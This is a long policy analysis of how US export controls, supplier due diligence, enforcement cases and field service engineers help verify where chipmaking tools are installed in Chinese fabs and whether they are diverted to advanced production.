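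Some of the method would transfer easily to China's mature fabs. BIS could approve a fab at a particular address for a year, set the number of tools, require a record of each serial number and make renewal depend on a visit. It could also limit approval to a single building, which would deal with neighbouring fabs better than a postal address does. The December 2024 exception for certain listed fabs already works partly this way.

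The safeguard of a foreign parent company would not carry over to SMIC's fabs. SMIC's head office is in China, so the group's records fall under the same government as the fab's. SMIC also has more to gain from diverting tools than Samsung does, because US rules restrict what SMIC's advanced fabs can buy.

BIS would also have less to offer an unlisted mature fab in China. Samsung accepted reviews in exchange for tools it would otherwise have needed a licence to receive. An unlisted mature fab can already buy many of the tools it wants without a licence, so its owner would gain little by inviting inspections. To make a similar exchange, BIS would first have to require licences for more of those tools or persuade the fab that it might lose its present access.

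## Customer statements and supplier certification

When a tool needs no licence, no official has to approve the order before it ships. The supplier decides whether the sale is lawful, and BIS relies on its judgment. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the agency's know-your-customer guidance, calls industry a "front line of defense" against harmful exports. The supplier relies on the customer for information, because only a fab's owner knows everything that happens inside it.

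### One order, from enquiry to installation

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker orders a deposition tool from an American company. The chipmaker is not on the Entity List, and the tool is not on the countrywide list. Building A on the chipmaker's campus makes 14-nanometre chips. Building B, which has no bridge to Building A, makes 28-nanometre chips with flat transistors. The chipmaker wants the tool for Building B.

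The supplier will probably ask for an end-use statement, a signed document in which the customer names the building and the chips it will make there. If the sale needed a licence, the supplier would have to collect supporting documents for its application, often including a statement from China's commerce ministry. This sale doesn't need one, so the end-use statement stays between the customer and the supplier unless officials ask for it later. So far the supplier has only the customer's word for where the tool will go and what Building B makes.

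The supplier then screens the customer by comparing the names of everyone involved with US government lists. A match is good evidence, but the absence of one is weaker evidence because the lists are incomplete. The supplier can also check old advertising. BIS treats it as a red flag if a customer's website or marketing indicated before 7 October 2022, when the controls began, that it could make advanced chips. This check would catch a fab that later deleted the claim, but not one that developed its advanced process afterwards or never advertised it.

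Screening by name can also miss a listed company's subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies. The rule required a supplier that knew a customer had a listed owner to work out the size of the owner's stake or, if it could not, to get any licence the owner's listing required. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

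If the screening finds nothing, the supplier concludes that it needs no license. It enters "NLR" (no license required) in its electronic export filing, which BIS defines as a certification. The US government then has a record of the sale, but the certification is the supplier's own statement, based largely on what the customer told it.

A freight company can confirm that a tool reached the campus, but it may not know which building received it. If the buildings share an address, the delivery receipt does not show which one the tool went to, and the customer's staff may take the crates from the gate.

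Installation is the supplier's first chance to check a tool's location directly. If the supplier's own engineers install the tool, they know which building it is in and when it was installed. If the customer uses its own staff or a contractor, the supplier still has only the customer's word, which is one reason BIS treats a refusal of routine installation as a red flag. Even the supplier's engineers see only where the tool is at installation, so the supplier relies on the end-use statement for what it will process later.

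#### What a signature is worth

A customer's statement is useful evidence only if dishonest customers are less likely to sign it than honest ones. Suppose 200 mature fabs order tools and 10 of them intend to use theirs for advanced chips. All 190 honest fabs sign the statement, and so do 9 of the 10 dishonest ones. Of the 199 fabs that signed, 4.5 percent are dishonest, compared with 5 percent of all 200.

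A company that is ready to divert a tool will seldom refuse to sign a statement about its use, so customer statements are more useful after the sale than before it. A statement records what the customer claimed, so if the tool is later found in a different building, the customer cannot easily say that the supplier misunderstood. Detailed statements are also easier to test. "For mature production" can hardly be contradicted, whereas a named building, a process and a monthly output can be compared with the size of the order.

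### What counts as knowledge

Many of the rules on end uses apply only if the supplier has "knowledge". The definition, which the law firm MassPoint quotes, covers positive knowledge that something exists or is substantially certain to happen, and "awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Conscious disregard of known facts and wilful avoidance of facts both count as evidence of that awareness.

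The phrase "high probability" has been in the export rules since 1996 and in US anti-bribery law since 1988, according to an article published by NYU. In both, it is meant to catch people who deliberately avoid finding out. The definition gives no percentage, and the article reduces it to what the supplier really thought was happening.

In the example, a convincing lie from the customer does not by itself put the supplier in breach of this rule. That changes if a salesperson hears from the customer's engineers that Building B will start making 14-nanometre chips next spring. The definition includes future events, and BIS warns that a company can be liable for what one employee knows. The salesperson's manager may never learn of the conversation, so BIS tells companies to set up procedures that bring such information to senior staff. It says that failing to do so could be a form of "self-blinding".

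BIS's example of self-blinding is a company that tells its sales force to ask customers not to discuss the real end use. A policy of avoiding bad news does not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a harsher penalty.

But the guidance doesn't require suppliers to investigate every customer. If there is no red flag and no specific rule to the contrary, a supplier may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to "go behind" it. If there is a red flag, the supplier must:

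1. ask about the end use, the end user and the destination
2. reconsider everything it knows in the light of the answers
3. go ahead only if the answers explain or justify the red flag, and otherwise drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application.

A supplier must not block information that would reach it in the normal course of business, but it does not have to seek out more. This gives it some reason not to ask extra questions, since each one could turn up a red flag that it then has to resolve. The guidance seldom specifies what counts as an adequate explanation, so a customer can sometimes answer doubts about its first statement with a second one.

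Exporters have no guarantee that following these steps will protect them. In October 2004 BIS proposed a safe harbour for exporters who took set precautions, according to the Federal Register. The proposal would also have deleted a sentence saying that the guidance "does not change or interpret" the regulations. That sentence was still in the guidance in January 2026, which suggests BIS never adopted the proposal in full.

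### When the supplier cannot tell what a fab makes

BIS requires a licence to sell chipmaking tools to a Chinese fab even when the supplier does not know whether the fab makes advanced chips. This partly removes the incentive to avoid finding out, because not knowing makes the sale harder.

A supplier that admits doubt about what a building makes can lose the order, because the licence it would then need will probably be refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes denial for customers headquartered in China, although it decides case by case when an unrestricted foreign tool does the same job. The supplier therefore has a strong interest in being able to say that it knows the building makes only mature-node chips.

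The rule requires the supplier to know what the building makes, but the general guidance lets it rely on the customer's answer unless something looks wrong. This reliance is the weak point of the arrangement. Even on shared sites, where BIS expects suppliers to do more, it has not told them which documents to collect. A careful supplier could ask for a floor plan showing the tool's position, details of the process run on each line in the building, and the right to return and inspect. The first two would still come from the customer, but the supplier could compare them with what it already knows about the site.

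A supplier that is still unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Sometimes the supplier knows the facts but not how the law applies to them. In BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), a commenter asked whether a research fab that makes only prototypes, and could not make chips in series, counts as a place of production. BIS invited the commenter to send details instead of answering yes or no.

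BIS can also settle the question itself by telling a supplier that it needs a licence for a particular customer. BIS can give this notice orally if it confirms it in writing within two working days. The April 2026 letters about two Hua Hong plants appear to have worked much like this. A supplier that has received no such notice must still find out for itself whether it needs a licence.

### Four red flags for new orders

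BIS added eight red flags in December 2024. One concerns connected buildings, two concern requests to service tools with a doubtful history, and one helps suppliers decide whether US law covers a foreign-made tool. The other four (Red Flags 20, 21, 24 and 25) help suppliers judge a new order without relying entirely on the customer's account.

#### Red Flag 20: a tool too advanced for the fab

If a fab says it makes 96-layer memory but orders an etcher designed to cut holes through more than 200 layers, the mismatch indicates under Red Flag 20 that the fab makes advanced chips or plans to. The supplier must resolve the mismatch before going ahead. An older red flag applies when a customer has denied any advanced use but orders items typically used only or mainly for advanced chips. Red Flag 20 applies even without such a denial.

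BIS's examples for Red Flag 20 are tools on the countrywide list, which need a licence for China anyway. But a supplier can also learn something about the building from an order for one of these tools, which gives it reason to doubt the same fab's orders for ordinary tools. Each supplier sees only its own orders, though, so if a fab bought a listed etcher from one company and its cleaning tools from another, the second company would notice nothing. Red Flag 20 is also little help with tools that do the same job on old and new production lines.

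#### Red Flag 21: a buyer that could not use the tool

If a trading company with no fab orders deposition tools, someone else must be the real user, and the supplier has to find out who before it ships. BIS notes that suppliers ordinarily customise such equipment for the user or install it themselves, so they would typically know who the user is.

If the trading company names a fab, the supplier can test the answer by contacting the fab directly, agreeing the configuration with its engineers and insisting on installing the tools there. If the supplier does none of this, it is still relying on an unsupported statement.

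#### Red Flag 24: familiar managers at a new company

Red Flag 24 covers new customers whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, especially if the supplier sold similar goods to that company before. The concern is that the new customer is doing the listed company's work. An example would be a start-up that orders the same etchers the supplier used to sell to a now-listed fab, and whose head of etching held the same job at that fab.

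McGuire claims that GTX Semiconductor's founders set it up to get round the controls on its listed parent. BIS seems to have this kind of company in mind. However, engineers change jobs for ordinary reasons, and new fabs need experienced staff. Because many of China's leading chipmakers are listed, this red flag will probably catch some innocent start-ups. It is a reason to ask who owns the new company, who is paying for the tools and where they will be installed.

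#### Red Flag 25: an order designed for somebody else

A supplier might modify a chamber to suit one fab's process and then, some months after BIS lists that fab, receive a request for the same modified chamber from a new customer. Red Flag 25 would apply because the new customer may have taken over the listed fab's operations.

This red flag is probably the most informative of the four. The supplier can spot the match from its own design records without asking the customer, and an unconnected company would seldom need a part customized for another fab. The customer can avoid the red flag by ordering the standard version, but it may then have to modify the part itself.

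A buyer's link to a listed group is sometimes obvious. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) names two Chinese research companies that had acquired or tried to acquire American tools or components, creating a risk that these would support advanced production at listed companies' facilities. One was SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai), and a supplier could see its connection to SMIC from the name, without studying its management.

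### A reporting scheme for one fab in Wuhan

BIS asks for much more evidence under License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility, which lets suppliers ship less sensitive goods to certain listed fabs if they report on those fabs. The only fab eligible at the start was Wuhan Xinxin Semiconductor Manufacturing. BIS listed it because it posed a significant risk of becoming involved in advanced chips, but did not accuse it of already making them.

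BIS's *License Exception Restricted Fabrication “Facility” (RFF)* sets out the supplier's duties:

| When | What the supplier sends to BIS |
|---|---|
| 45 days before shipment | The user's name and address, a description of the item, its price and the expected shipping date |
| Within 30 days of installing a tool | The user's name and address, a description of the tool, the installation date and a reference to the earlier notice |
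| Every 1 February | A report that the supplier has confirmed that the installed tools are not making advanced-node chips |
| Within one business day of learning of a change | A notice that the tool's use has changed to advanced-node production |

The first notice gives BIS more than six weeks to object, though it is not a request for permission. The yearly reports continue while the supplier services the tools and for at least five years after the last service, so a supplier may have to vouch for a tool that none of its engineers has seen for four years.

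The exception covers neither the most sensitive tools nor the middle category of tools with both advanced and mature uses. The fab may not use the goods it receives to make advanced chips, or to install, run or repair the more sensitive tools it already has. The second condition matters because a fab could otherwise import ordinary parts to keep a restricted scanner working. It is also hard to check, since some parts will fit both restricted and ordinary machines.

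These reports would give BIS a dated record of each tool's arrival and installation, which it does not routinely get for an unlisted mature fab. But the regulation does not require a serial number or building name, so the reports would not show which building a tool is in when the whole campus has one address. The regulation also does not specify how the supplier must confirm the tool's use each year. A supplier could send an engineer to examine production records, or could email the customer and file the reply.

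The supplier must report a change within one business day, but this duty starts only when the supplier has knowledge of the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected few or no such notices if everyone kept to the other conditions. That forecast is reasonable for honest users, but it means BIS could not tell from an absence of notices whether the fab was complying or the supplier had failed to notice a change.

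It is unclear whether any supplier has used the exception. The government could find out easily, because exporters who rely on it must enter the code C72 in their filings. According to a notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C72* (2024), the filing system returns an error if an exporter combines the code with an excluded category of goods. This check catches careless filings, but not those that list the wrong category for the tool.

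BIS amended the exception in January 2025, six weeks after creating it, and kept all four deadlines. A November 2026 rule does not seem to have changed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists that rule's main changes, which concern data centres, AI chips and their design, and mentions no changes to the exception or to the red flags for chipmaking tools.

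### Why a supplier might or might not look closely

Suppliers are in a better position to check than BIS is. They discuss the customer's process before the sale, configure the tool to suit it, and often install it. Their account managers may know the fab's engineers, and have learned more about the customer over years than an official can in one visit. Suppliers also face penalties if they sell with knowledge of a forbidden use, and a large toolmaker risks its reputation with BIS, which decides its licence applications.

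Suppliers have a lot to lose by finding a problem, because so much of the leading toolmakers' revenue comes from China. A supplier that reports a customer may lose the order and years of parts and service sales, and a less careful competitor may take the business.

The five toolmakers gave the House committee only general assurances about their compliance and procedures, and the committee did not test those assurances. Some or all of the companies may have excellent procedures, but outsiders cannot judge them without knowing how often a company has turned down an order or asked to inspect a building.

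A supplier will probably also check more carefully if it is more likely to be caught. Suppose it would make $2 million in profit on a tool and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the customer will use the tool for advanced chips. Selling would probably be illegal. If the customer does misuse the tool, officials have a 10 percent chance of discovering it and proving what the supplier knew, and the penalty would be $20 million. The expected penalty is then $1.2 million (0.6 × 0.1 × $20 million), so a supplier that cared only about money would sell. If the officials' chance were 20 percent, the expected penalty would be $2.4 million, and the same supplier would not sell.

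## What enforcement cases show

When BIS penalises a supplier, it publishes details from the supplier's orders and emails, which outsiders otherwise never see. In early 2026 BIS settled with four companies over goods that reached SMIC, according to an overview by the research firm Kharon (2026). The published details identify the SMIC company that received the goods, but not the building.

### Applied Materials

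The largest of the four settlements concerned ion implanters, the tools that fire ions into silicon. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes 54 unlicensed deliveries of implanter equipment to SMIC between March 2021 and June 2022, and two attempted ones, worth about $126 million in total. Implanters of this type had mostly needed no licence for SMIC until September 2020, when BIS imposed a requirement in a letter to Applied Materials. SMIC joined the Entity List that December.

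Applied had built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to China. For SMIC alone, it changed the route:

1. SMIC placed an order, and the Gloucester factory partly built the modules.
2. The factory sent them to South Korea with almost all the parts needed to finish them.
3. Applied's Korean subsidiary and a local contractor completed and tested the modules. One module of the high-current models just sat in storage there.
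4. The subsidiary shipped everything to SMIC, where the modules joined an outer enclosure and an automation unit sent from Singapore.

Applied had begun discussing this route in the spring of 2020, before it needed a licence. The day after BIS's letter arrived, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. Applied also sought licences to ship directly from Gloucester, but it feared that SMIC would switch to foreign competitors while the applications were pending. Applied stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere.

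#### The legal argument

Applied's trade-compliance staff reasoned that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the implanters into foreign products. They therefore applied the exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts and concluded that Applied needed no licence. They relied heavily on the number of hours worked in South Korea.

BIS replied that substantial transformation is a customs concept that appears nowhere in the export rules. Applied had started making each machine in the United States for a particular SMIC order, then shipped nearly all the remaining parts from there. Finishing and testing the machines abroad did not change their American origin. The exemption for products with a small share of American content covers only foreign-made products, so it did not apply.

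The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) that BIS cited evidence of active evasion. BIS uses milder language in its order, where it repeatedly calls Applied's view a misunderstanding. Either way, Applied knew the customer was SMIC. Its software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when a shipment met their checklist for substantial transformation.

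#### Where the implanters went

BIS lists the date, value, model and SMIC subsidiary for each delivery. Adding up the list gives these totals:

| SMIC subsidiary | Deliveries | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC North (Beijing) | 29 | $63.3 million |
| SMIC Shenzhen | 10 | $22.2 million |
| SMIC South | 8 | $19.5 million |
| SMIC Tianjin | 5 | $10.0 million |
| SMIC Shanghai | 1 | $2.0 million |
| SMIC Beijing | 1 | $1.4 million |

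The list does not give serial numbers or buildings, so it does not show, for example, whether any of SMIC South's eight implanters went to the 7-nanometre line that McGuire describes there. BIS did not need to know, because it had put the whole subsidiary on the Entity List and a delivery to any of its buildings required a licence.

In the emails, SMIC's leaders urged Applied to hurry because a shortage of implanters was holding up SMIC North's expansion. An investigator could therefore link the 29 deliveries to that expansion, but would still need installation records to find the machines.

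SMIC also bought 180 tools from Applied between 2016 and 2020, for about $1.4 billion. Most needed no licence at the time. BIS says that they all went into SMIC's fabs and that many still run, but it does not say which fabs. The published file would not show whether SMIC has since moved any of them from one building to another.

#### How the case came to light

It is not clear what first drew the government's attention. Applied disclosed in October 2022 that federal prosecutors in Massachusetts had subpoenaed it about shipments to customers in China. The subject became public a year later, when Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported a criminal investigation into shipments to SMIC through South Korea (*US chip gear maker Applied Materials under criminal probe for shipments to*, carried in the South China Morning Post).

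The Commerce Department sent its own subpoena in November 2023 and another later, according to Asia Financial's *Applied Materials in Hot Water for Gear Sent to China Chipmaker*. A subpoena gives investigators much better access to a supplier's files than an end-use check gives them to a Chinese fab, because American courts have jurisdiction over the supplier. Arnold & Porter notes that the government appears not to have brought criminal charges.

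#### The settlement

Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the equipment. According to BIS (2026), this was the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty the agency had ever imposed. BIS also said that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked for the company.

Applied must also audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027 and give BIS the results. If it fails to pay or to complete the audits on time, BIS can ban it from American export trade for three years. The threat of a ban would probably deter Applied more than the fine, since about 90 percent of its revenue came from abroad. A fine of twice the sale price is a weak deterrent if a supplier is unlikely to be caught. If the supplier makes a 40 percent profit on a tool, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the chance of being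 caught is above 20 percent.

### Exyte

The January 2026 settlement with Exyte, a German company that designs and builds factories, concerned goods that Chinese suppliers delivered inside China. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* says that between March 2021 and March 2022 Exyte's Shanghai affiliate caused the transfer of 884 items worth about $2.85 million to SMIC Beijing. The items, none of which was a chipmaking tool, were mostly flowmeters and pressure gauges, with one industrial controller and six devices that protect equipment from dips in voltage. The six devices made up 59 percent of the value.

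The affiliate knew that SMIC Beijing would use the items to build a fab, but did not realise that American law could require a licence for a delivery between Chinese companies. The distributors had no corporate tie to Exyte, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99-Related Violations in China* (2026), but BIS held Exyte responsible for causing the transfers.

BIS's account names the customer but gives no address, building or contract for the project. BIS could prove its case without identifying the site because the customer was on the Entity List. But Exyte could hardly have arranged the deliveries without knowing which project they were for, so its files probably identify the site.

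Construction contractors are a promising source for verifiers. A contractor that fits out a fab needs drawings of the gas, power and exhaust connections, and these often show where particular tools will stand. The contractor's evidence would be strongest for a new building, and of little use for locating tools that the owner moved after it left.

Exyte discovered and investigated the transfers itself, then reported them to BIS. It paid $1.5 million, about half the value of the goods. BIS also considered Exyte's improvements to its compliance programme, and did not require audits or threaten an export ban.

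### How BIS established the destination in two smaller cases

Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026) reports that Solventum, an American medical products company, helped to supply 87 membrane contactors, a type of filtering equipment, to SMIC South between December 2023 and January 2024. Solventum's internal order form and the purchase order both indicated the destination with the abbreviation "SMSC", which the Entity List gives as another name for SMIC South.

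Solventum had known since November 2022 that the goods were for SMIC South. BIS partially suspended Solventum's licences for that customer a year later, but the company went ahead with the order without seeking a new licence. It paid $1.6 million to settle the case, which also included a charge over nine contactors for another listed chipmaker. The abbreviation was good evidence against Solventum because the company had written it down before any dispute arose, but the abbreviation identified only the customer.

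Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company, sold wafer-cleaning brushes to SMIC. According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026), it made 18 illegal sales, worth about $400,000, between May 2021 and May 2024. It sold through two Chinese distributors but sometimes shipped the brushes directly to SMIC Beijing or SMIC North, so it had the delivery addresses. It had no formal export-compliance policy. In response to an inquiry from BIS, a senior executive said the company had not known that such ordinary goods needed a licence, and it stopped selling to the two SMIC companies once it learned of the rule. The letter does not explain what prompted the inquiry.

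Suppliers may find it harder in future to get customers' names from distributors. Fisher-Owens, a specialist in export controls, told Kharon that until recently exporters could require Chinese distributors to disclose their customers' full names. He expects less cooperation now that Beijing has told Chinese businesses to ignore some US sanctions. If a distributor won't name the customer, the supplier is unlikely to learn which building will receive the goods.

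### The McDonnell Douglas machine tools

In the 1990s, American authorities learned that some export-controlled machines for making aircraft parts had gone to the wrong site in China. The Commerce Department had licensed the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in 1994 to export the machines to a Chinese state aviation company. The buyer was to use them at a planned machining centre in Beijing to make parts for civilian airliners. Six of them instead went to an aircraft factory in Nanchang, about 800 miles to the south, which did both military and civilian work.

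The Commerce Department learned of the diversion in April 1995 from the seller, McDonnell Douglas, rather than from a government inspector, according to a 1996 GAO report to Congress. GAO found that Commerce did not open a formal investigation for another six months. The department refused to let the tools stay in Nanchang, and they went to an approved factory in Shanghai. GAO judged that no one had misused them before the move.

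The breach was easier to recognise than a move across a fab campus would be. The licences required the buyer to use the tools for the airliner programme and to store them in one place until the Beijing centre was ready, so the breach was clear once McDonnell Douglas knew that the tools were in Nanchang. A tool sold to a mature fab without a licence has no such conditions. A supplier that later saw the tool in the building next door would first have to work out whether the move was illegal.

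Distance also helped, because a factory in Nanchang is easy to tell apart from one in Beijing. Two fabs on one campus are harder to distinguish, since they may share an address, an owner and even staff. The seller's report is still encouraging for verifiers, because it shows that a company with commercial interests in China will sometimes report a problem with its own sale.

### Why no case concerns a tool moved next door

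No published enforcement case appears to be about a tool that its owner moved between buildings on one fab campus. The four SMIC settlements all concern supplies to companies on the Entity List. So do the 2025 and 2026 penalties against Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, and Bosch, a German engineering company, which BIS lists on its *News and Updates* page. That page does not seem to include the Exyte, Solventum or Coastal cases, so it may also omit other small cases.

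The lack of cases could mean that owners rarely move tools illegally, or that BIS rarely finds out when they do. Suppose Chinese owners had made 50 illegal moves, each with a 1 percent chance of ending in a published case. The chance of seeing no cases would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If each move instead had a 10 percent chance of ending in a published case, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The absence of cases would therefore be reassuring only if BIS were good at detecting moves, and the record of end-use checks gives little reason to think it is.

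BIS might also discover a move without publishing a case:

- **Delay.** The four SMIC settlements came roughly two to four years after the last shipment or transfer in each case. BIS may not publish a case about a tool moved in 2025 until 2028 or 2029.
- **Reach.** The person who moves a tool usually works for its Chinese owner. BIS can more easily fine a supplier with business in the United States, and might respond to the owner by adding it to the Entity List or telling suppliers to stop shipping.
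- **Proof.** BIS can establish an illegal sale to a listed company from an order and a delivery record. An illegal move is harder to prove, because BIS would have to trace a particular machine from one building to another.

There are also reasons to think such moves are rare. Sending wafers to a neighbouring fab is usually easier than moving a tool. In the years covered by the Applied case, SMIC's listed subsidiaries were also receiving new implanters straight from the maker, so they had less need to take them from other fabs. This second reason has weakened as the United States has tightened its controls and penalised suppliers.

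This record does not show whether illegal moves are common or rare. Applied's two audits, with reports due in July 2027 and July 2028, may add a little evidence because they must cover transfers of its equipment within China as well as exports. But Applied can audit only the moves it knows about, and if a customer relocated an implanter without its help, the company might have no record of the move.

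## Field service engineers as observers

Toolmakers often know more than officials about where a tool is, because their field service engineers install it in the customer's fab and keep returning to repair and upgrade it. Fab owners let these engineers in because a broken tool costs money, whereas American officials need the Chinese commerce ministry's permission for every visit. A leading toolmaker's staff probably enter a single large fab more often in a year than BIS makes end-use checks in all of China.

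ASML is an example of how much a toolmaker can know about its machines if it does all the work on them itself. In 2026 the company responded to an allegation by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that China had obtained one of its EUV machines. ASML told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 it had made, including 26 no longer in service, and that none was in China, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine*. It said that only ASML can transport the machines and that, inside customers' fabs, its own engineers handle the parts it ships. It also monitors the machines online. This is the company's own assurance, but it is specific enough for an official to test by asking to see a few of the 340.

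ASML has less control over its DUV scanners in China, where owners have more ways to repair them without its help. Chinese fabs have about 343 of its immersion models, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). What ASML knows about these machines depends on which jobs the owners still give its engineers.

### What each job reveals

Installation gives the most reliable record of where a tool is, because the engineer works beside it for days or weeks and can note its serial number, its building and its position on the floor. The engineer may also see which machines are nearby and judge whether a mature-node line would need them.

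Before the fab takes over the tool, the engineer and the fab's staff run test wafers to confirm that it performs as the contract promises. For a scanner, they measure overlay and the number of wafers processed per hour. These acceptance tests usually show what the tool can do rather than what the owner will make with it, but the owner's targets can offer a clue. A fab that insists on much tighter overlay than 28-nanometre chips need may be planning to make more advanced chips, or may just want a margin for wear.

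Engineers can learn much more about how a tool is used from requests for help with a process than from routine repairs, because a pump fails in much the same way whatever the fab is making. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a conversation from 2023, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave the example of a fab that has trouble depositing a 36-nanometre copper line and asks the toolmaker to tune the machine. He said TSMC's 7-nanometre process uses copper lines of that size and no 14-nanometre process does. An engineer who knew this could recognise a 7-nanometre production line from the request alone. Doug O'Laughlin, another analyst in the conversation, said buyers of the newest tools have to work closely with the maker to use them well.

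A supplier can estimate how heavily a tool is used from orders for spare parts, without sending an engineer. Suppose a scanner part wears out after 600,000 exposure passes, and the owner says the scanner handles 5,000 mature wafers a month at 10 passes each. At 50,000 passes a month, the part should last a year. If it wears out in just under seven months, the scanner has been making about 90,000 passes a month. The extra 40,000 would be enough for about 1,300 advanced wafers a month at 30 passes each. However, the supplier usually sees only the order for a new part, and the owner may be stockpiling in case the rules tighten. The parts may also go to a central warehouse, so the order is poor evidence of where the scanner is.

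To upgrade a tool, the engineer has to examine its existing hardware and software, and so learns where it is and how the owner has changed it. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on hardware, software and technology that make certain DUV scanners more productive. The same rule covers software keys, the codes that let a customer use a program or machine. If BIS starts to require a licence for the software after the sale, for example because it has listed the owner, the supplier needs a licence to send the next renewal key. Each renewal is therefore an occasion to ask who is using the tool, but it doesn't show where the tool is, because the supplier can send the key by email.

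Regular service visits make it harder to move a tool and hide the move. Suppose the owner knows when the engineer will come, and needs three weeks to move a tool next door and another three to bring it back. The tool could then work in the other building for at most seven weeks between visits if the engineer comes every 13 weeks, and not at all if the engineer comes every six. Breakdowns are a bigger problem for the owner because they can happen while the tool is in the other building. The owner must then let the engineer into that building, move the broken tool back, or do without the toolmaker's help.

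### What engineers cannot see

An engineer who sees a wafer box arrive at a tool and leave doesn't know where it goes next. The box may have come from the advanced building and may be returning there. To follow it, the engineer would need access to the fab's production software, which few repairs require. The owner can also empty the tool before the engineer arrives, or run only mature-node wafers during the visit.

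The fab's owner decides which rooms a visiting engineer may enter. It can escort the engineer to one tool and back, and ban phones and cameras. These are reasonable precautions for a company whose suppliers also work for its competitors. But if a toolmaker's staff can't enter the advanced building, they won't know whether one of their own machines has been installed there.

Engineers also know mainly about their own company's machines. An ASML engineer may recognise an American etcher in the next row, but has no record of where it should be and no reason to note its serial number. To cover the whole fab, someone would have to combine records from the five leading toolmakers and many smaller ones. These companies compete with each other and owe their customers confidentiality.

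Some of what field engineers see may never reach the supplier's head office. O'Laughlin, who stressed that he did not know, wondered whether Applied Materials had an all-Chinese service force that dealt with the fabs and then with the company's global service business. Under that arrangement, headquarters might receive little more than a fault report and an invoice.

Owners can also turn to independent repairers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* relays a *Financial Times* report that independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated parts at several leading fabs, including some of SMIC's, without ASML's staff. The fabs obtained the wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems through secondary markets, in some cases from tools dismantled abroad. A team with these skills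 might also be able to help an owner move a scanner, and ASML might not find out until its own engineers next visited.

### Red Flags 22 and 23

Red Flags 22 and 23, among those BIS added in December 2024, make a service request a reason to check compliance. Suppliers had mostly looked for red flags before a sale, but these two can arise years later, when the owner needs help with a machine already in China.

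Red Flag 22 applies when exporting or transferring a tool would need a licence, from BIS or another government, and the supplier is unsure whether anyone obtained one. BIS gives the example of a supplier with information that the user probably had no licence, such as when BIS would presumptively deny one for that tool and destination. The supplier must resolve the doubt before it services, installs or upgrades the tool. Otherwise it risks breaking the rule against dealing in goods it knows were exported or transferred illegally.

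Suppose an American supplier installed an etcher in a mature building without a licence. Two years later the owner asks for a repair, and the engineer finds the etcher in a different building. The serial number matches the installation record, but the location doesn't. If the second building makes advanced chips, the move probably needed a licence that BIS would have refused. The engineer can discover the problem by comparing the tool with the supplier's records, without seeing any wafers.

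An American supplier would normally have to refuse to support a tool in a building it knew to be an advanced fab, whatever the tool's history. Red Flag 22 makes more difference when the supplier is unsure what the building makes, or when a used tool reaches a mature fab through a dealer. The flag also covers other governments' licences, so an American company that supplies parts or software for a Dutch scanner may have to ask about the scanner's Dutch licence.

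Red Flag 23 applies if a third party has altered a tool after export for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. The independent upgrades at Chinese fabs could fit this description. A toolmaker's engineer who opened one of these machines for routine maintenance might find an unfamiliar wafer stage, and the supplier would then have to ask what it was for. The answer may be unclear because, as Tom's Hardware notes, it is hard to distinguish a like-for-like replacement from an upgrade, both technically and legally. Red Flag 23 also does not specify whether the owner's own staff count as a third party.

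Neither red flag would appear if the owner left the tool unaltered in its proper building and ran advanced wafers through it. The supplier would notice only if the engineer saw other evidence, such as a process problem specific to a more advanced chip.

BIS may also never learn about the tools that suppliers do notice, because a supplier that cannot resolve the red flag can refuse the job without reporting it. The owner then knows that the supplier suspects something and can hire someone else. It would help verifiers if suppliers had to report at least the serial number and location of any tool they refused to service for this reason.

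### The American withdrawal of October 2022

American toolmakers had already lost most of their access to advanced Chinese fabs. From 12 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required "US persons" to obtain a licence for activities that supported the development or production of certain chips in China. The term covers American companies, as well as US citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, so an American employee of ASML could break the rule by repairing a Dutch machine without a licence.

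Companies began withdrawing staff at once. Pan, Cao and Qu's *Tech war* reported that an internal ASML memo told American staff, including green card holders, not to serve customers in China directly or indirectly until further notice. Lam Research and KLA withdrew American engineers supporting equipment at YMTC and other Chinese customers. According to its memo, ASML was still assessing which fabs the restriction affected, so even a company with its own people in these fabs could not immediately tell which ones the new rule covered.

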